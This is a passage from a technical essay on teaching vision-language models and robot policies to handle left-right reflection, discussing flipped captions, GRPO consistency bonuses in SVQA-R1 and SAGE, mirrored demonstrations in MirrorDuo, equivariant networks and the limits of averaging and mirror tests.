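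Captions are harder to correct than one-word labels, because "right" can also mean "correct" or "directly", as in "right behind the van". *Augment the Pairs* (Yi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model to find the objects that a caption mentions, reports that exchanging "left" and "right" in captions can introduce errors. Leaving a picture unflipped if its caption contains either word is safe, but the model then misses the examples that could teach it direction. Results were better when these pictures were also flipped and their captions rewritten using a list of terms such as "leftmost" and "upper-left". On phrases that pick out a particular object, the full method raised average precision, a standard detection score, from 46.9 to 50.2. The method also included blurring, masking and colour changes, so the flips account for only part of the gain.

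A model trained on a picture and its mirror image with swapped labels can learn the two as separate examples and still fail to swap its answer for a picture of a new road.

### Comparing the scores on both views

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for how it does on the pair. Two recent methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times. Each answer earns a reward rᵢ, which GRPO converts into

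Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Wang and Ling (2025) applied this to photographs and their flipped copies in *SVQA-R1*, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They had GPT-4o rewrite the question and answer for each flipped photograph, but it tended to swap "left" and "right" mechanically, which produced contradictions. For example, if the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" is "yes" before the flip, then afterward either the question should say "right" or the answer should be "no", but changing both makes the label wrong. Most of the rewritten pairs were correct once they told GPT-4o in the prompt to check them.

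The model writes eight answers for each view. Half of an answer's reward depends on its format and half on how close its meaning is to the reference answer's, which a separate language network measures. If one view averages higher on meaning than the other, its good answers lose the difference. For example, if the original view averages 0.9 and the flipped view 0.5, every original answer that scored above 0.5 loses 0.4.

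This penalty lowers the reward for good answers to one picture without raising it for good answers to the other. GRPO's division by σ may also cancel most of the penalty's effect. If every answer scored either 1 or 0 for meaning and all had the right format, the penalty would narrow the gap between right and wrong answers, but σ would shrink by the same factor, so Aᵢ wouldn't change. The penalty can affect training only because the scores for meaning are graded. But with graded scores, two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" may count as close in meaning.

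Adding the paired method raised the success rate on Q-Spatial++ from 52.48% to 58.42%, or from 53 to 59 correct answers out of 101. The questions are all about distances, which reflection leaves unchanged, and any estimate within a factor of two counts as correct. On a broader set of questions from the same source as the training data, accuracy rose only from 60.35% to 60.77%. Neither test pairs a picture with its reflection, so these results don't show whether the model learned to swap its answers.

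### Rewarding pairs with two correct answers

Liu and colleagues' method, which they call SAGE, comes closer to the goal. At each step the model gives eight answers to a question and four to a transformed version, whose correct answer comes from the answer map. Let xᵢ be 1 if the i-th original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let ȳ be the share of correct answers to the transformed version. Besides the usual rewards for accuracy and format, each original answer earns a bonus of

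λ xᵢ ȳ,

with λ = 0.3. The transformed answers earn a matching bonus based on the share of correct originals. If six of the eight original answers and one of the four transformed answers are correct, each correct original earns an extra 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075, and the correct transformed answer earns 0.3 × 6/8 = 0.225. Wrong answers earn no bonus, even if they match. This condition matters because rewarding agreement alone had also increased the share of pairs that were consistent and wrong.

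Liu and colleagues prove that their bonus can cancel out too. If the accuracy reward is a for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus raises the reward for a correct original answer from a to a + λȳ. When the format rewards are equal, dividing by σ removes the difference. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B agree with the proof:

| Training | Consistency | Joint correctness | Average over 13 benchmarks |
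|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 24.1% | 43.8 |
| Original questions only | 62.3% | 28.8% | 47.7 |
| Original and transformed questions in turn | 68.9% | 35.3% | 51.4 |
| SAGE without the bonus | 74.9% | 43.9% | 51.6 |
| SAGE | 75.9% | 45.7% | 52.9 |

Joint correctness rose by 21.6 percentage points, 19.8 of which came without the bonus. The remaining 1.8 could be chance, since most of the results come from single training runs. The main benefit seems to come from training on correct labels for both versions and choosing the transformations well.

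SAGE changes its set of transformations as the model improves. It starts with six, and every 100 steps the model proposes another as a short program with an answer map. If the program passes automatic checks, SAGE tries it on at least 32 pairs and admits it if the model gets exactly one side wrong on at least 10% of them. SAGE uses up to three transformations at a time, giving priority to those with the highest U × J, where U is the one-sided failure rate and J is joint correctness. A transformation with U = 0.3 and J = 0.5 scores 0.15, while one with U = 0.3 and J = 0.1 scores 0.03, so training favours transformations that the model can already partly handle.

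SAGE stops using a transformation once U falls to 0.05 and J reaches 0.90, and brings it back if occasional checks show that performance on it has begun to decline. Without new proposals, joint correctness reached only 35.7%. Using every applicable transformation throughout training gave 40.3% and took 42.8 GPU-hours, compared with 26.8 for SAGE and 18.7 for training on the original questions alone.

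Scores also rose on all seven spatial benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | relations, counting and depth | 74.2 → 77.2 | 82.9 → 86.7 |
| SPAR-Bench | distances and relations in 3D scenes | 21.8 → 34.4 | 37.2 → 43.2 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | directions from different viewpoints | 37.4 → 44.1 | 42.0 → 46.2 |
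| MMSI-Bench | reasoning across several images | 26.4 → 32.3 | 26.2 → 34.8 |
| MindCube | reconstructing a scene from a few views | 29.5 → 44.5 | 26.4 → 48.4 |
| OST-Bench | following a scene over time | 38.1 → 46.3 | 25.7 → 46.1 |
| OmniSpatial | motion, spatial logic and perspective | 23.7 → 38.3 | 32.9 → 40.4 |

Some of this improvement is due to ordinary further training, since half of the 10,000 examples came from a collection of spatial questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained an average of 9.1 points over the 13 benchmarks, and training on the original questions alone accounted for 3.9 of them.

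The training also improved results on transformations that Liu and colleagues had left out of training. Consistency on these rose from 56.6% to 73.0% and joint correctness from 22.3% to 43.1%, so more than half of the pairs still contained an error. On the main set, 30.2% of all pairs were consistent but wrong. As with the untrained model, the pooled scores don't show how often the trained model swaps "left" and "right".

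### Mirrored demonstrations for robots

A robot's action is harder to mirror than a word, because the hand can move and turn in three dimensions. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, mirror whole demonstrations, including the camera pictures, the robot's recorded state and its actions. With the sideways direction as the first coordinate, a movement t and a rotation R become

t\* = Et and R\* = ERE,

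where E is the diagonal matrix with entries −1, 1 and 1. If the hand moves 10 centimetres to the right while turning clockwise as seen from above, the mirrored hand moves 10 centimetres to the left while turning anticlockwise. Tilting forward and opening the gripper stay the same.

Zhuang and colleagues record each hand pose relative to the starting pose, because if they reflected absolute positions, the mirrored movement could start away from the robot's hand. This also means they don't need to know exactly where the camera is. If a fixed camera is off-centre, they shift its image sideways until the hand lies on the mirror line.

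They then replace about half of the demonstrations in each training batch with mirrored ones. In a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, they had 200 demonstrations from one side of the workspace. The best version of this method succeeded 95% of the time on that side and 93% on the other, where no demonstrations had been recorded. On a task with a coffee machine, the same version succeeded 62% of the time on the first side and 33% on the other.

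The mirrored pictures are slightly wrong because the robot itself isn't symmetric. The joint at its wrist sticks out on one side, and a flip moves it to the other. Zhuang and colleagues make the model less sensitive to such details by blending random backgrounds into the training pictures and starting from an image network trained on ordinary photographs. They also add a few real demonstrations from the opposite side. On a real robot that had to put a soft toy in a bin, each version made 30 attempts per condition:

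| Method | Original side | Opposite side, no real demonstrations | Opposite side, 5 real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| With mirrored demonstrations | 26 | 6 | 25 |
| Equivariant network | 23 | 0 | 22 |

Mirrored demonstrations alone were not enough on the real robot, but adding them to five real demonstrations worked almost as well as using a full set. When demonstrations were plentiful, mirroring slightly lowered some success rates, though the differences could be due to chance. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that mirroring sometimes creates conflicting examples. A person can line up a nut by turning it clockwise or anticlockwise, so a mirrored demonstration and a real one may show it being turned in opposite directions from nearly the same position.

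The equivariant network in the last row builds the reflection rule into its layers. It is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them over many steps into a movement. Each refinement is equivariant, yet the network never succeeded on the opposite side without real demonstrations from that side. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the random noise added at each step, which breaks the symmetry of the whole process.

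That explanation seems incomplete. The noise stops individual movements from matching exactly, but it is as likely to push left as right, so the probabilities should still mirror, as they do for the driver who tosses a fair coin. Adding mirrored demonstrations also raised this network's success on the opposite side of the nut task from 0% to 54%, although an equivariant network should learn nothing new from them. Something else probably broke the symmetry as well, and the lopsided arm may have added to the problem. Zhuang and colleagues recommend the standard network with mirrored demonstrations, which trains faster and can start from an existing image network.

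*EquiVLA*, an anonymous project under review, builds a similar rule into a VLA, but for rotation instead of reflection. It combines the image encoder's outputs for several rotated views and replaces the part of the model that produces actions with an equivariant network. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 78.1% to 92.6%, with most of the gain coming from the new action network. On a real robot, it rose from 54% to 72%. However, the action network must be trained from scratch because existing weights don't fit its structure.

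### Averaging over both views

Any model can become exactly equivariant without training. Run it on the scene and on the reflection, undo the reflection on the second answer, and average the two. If p(a | x) is the probability that the model chooses action a in scene x, the averaged model is

p̄(a | x) = ½ [p(a | x) + p(h(a) | gx)].

To check that it is equivariant, apply the same formula to the reflected scene and the reflected action:

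p̄(h(a) | gx) = ½ [p(h(a) | gx) + p(h(h(a)) | g(gx))].

Two reflections cancel out, as do two uses of h, so the last term is p(a | x) and the right-hand side equals p̄(a | x). The proof assumes nothing about p, so it holds however well or badly the model drives, even if it ignores its input. In the highway study, the hazard vote matched the answer map exactly for much the same reason.

Take a model that always answers LEFT. On any road it gives p(LEFT | x) = 1 and p(RIGHT | x) = 0, so

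p̄(LEFT | x) = ½ (1 + 0) = ½ and p̄(RIGHT | x) = ½ (0 + 1) = ½.

The averaged model chooses left or right with equal probability. It satisfies the equivariance formula perfectly but steers into the lorry half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered LEFT to both the original and the reflection on 24 of the 144 highway frames. If each reply is treated as certain, averaging would give LEFT and RIGHT equal probability on all 24.

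In fact, averaging the probabilities leaves overall accuracy unchanged. Let c be the correct action on the original road, so that h(c) is correct on the reflection. The averaged model chooses c with probability

p̄(c | x) = ½ [p(c | x) + p(h(c) | gx)],

which is the original model's average chance of being right on the two roads. Averaging spreads the errors evenly over the pair but does not remove any.

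Always taking the most probable action can raise or lower accuracy. In the previous section's terms, the preference for LEFT over RIGHT is s + b on the original road and −s + b on the reflection. Undoing the reflection reverses the sign of the second preference, making it s − b, so averaging the two leaves the signal s and removes the habit b. The model with s = 1 and b = 2, which used to answer LEFT on both roads, now answers LEFT on the original and RIGHT on the reflection. If LEFT was correct on the original road, both answers are now correct. If s is −1 instead, the model still passes the mirror test but steers into the lorry on both roads.

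Averaging steering angles can make a controller less safe. The rule becomes f̄(x) = ½ [f(x) − f(gx)], so a controller that swerves 20 degrees left on both a road and its mirror image gets an average of zero. It then drives straight into the slow car on both roads, while the original swerve would have avoided a collision on one of them. Averaging also doubles the number of model calls, and any added delay matters in a moving vehicle.

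### What a mirror test measures after training

For an averaged model, testing action equivariance only checks that the programmer wrote the averaging correctly. Testing the model without the averaging still shows how large the habit was, because the tester can compare the two separate answers.

Training a model on flipped pictures, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that it will swap its answers on new roads. Failing a mirror test still reveals an error. Passing shows that the model has learned the swap for scenes like those in the test, so how much a pass shows depends on how different those scenes are from the training scenes. If a road was in the training set, its reflection effectively was too, so both belong on the same side of the train-test split, along with all the other frames from the same drive.

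Even on new roads, the model may swap its answers for the wrong reason. Suppose trees line the left side of the motorway in most training pictures where the left lane is free, and the model learns to swerve towards the trees. Reflection moves the trees and the lorry together, so the model correctly answers LEFT and then RIGHT. The tester can expose the shortcut by moving only the lorry into the left lane. The correct answer is now RIGHT, but the model still answers LEFT. Averaging over both views can't hide this failure, because the new picture is not a reflection of the old one.

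The tests held back from training should therefore be ones that a model cannot pass just by swapping its answer under reflection. Moving one object at a time is probably the most useful test for steering, provided the tester has an answer key and reports joint correctness on scenes with only one free lane. Transformations that change the answer in a different way, such as a quarter turn, can catch other consistent errors, and added obstacles test whether the model brakes. A plain grey picture is still a useful control for an averaged model, but the tester should compare probabilities instead of single replies. Averaging forces an even split between LEFT and RIGHT on the grey picture, so the same split on a road with one free lane means the lane had no effect on the choice.

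Some of the held-out scenes should also be physically mirrored, by moving the objects and leaving the camera in place, because flipped images alone can miss failures. The equivariant robot network's design should have made it swap sides on flipped images, but it failed all 30 attempts when the toy and the bin physically changed places.
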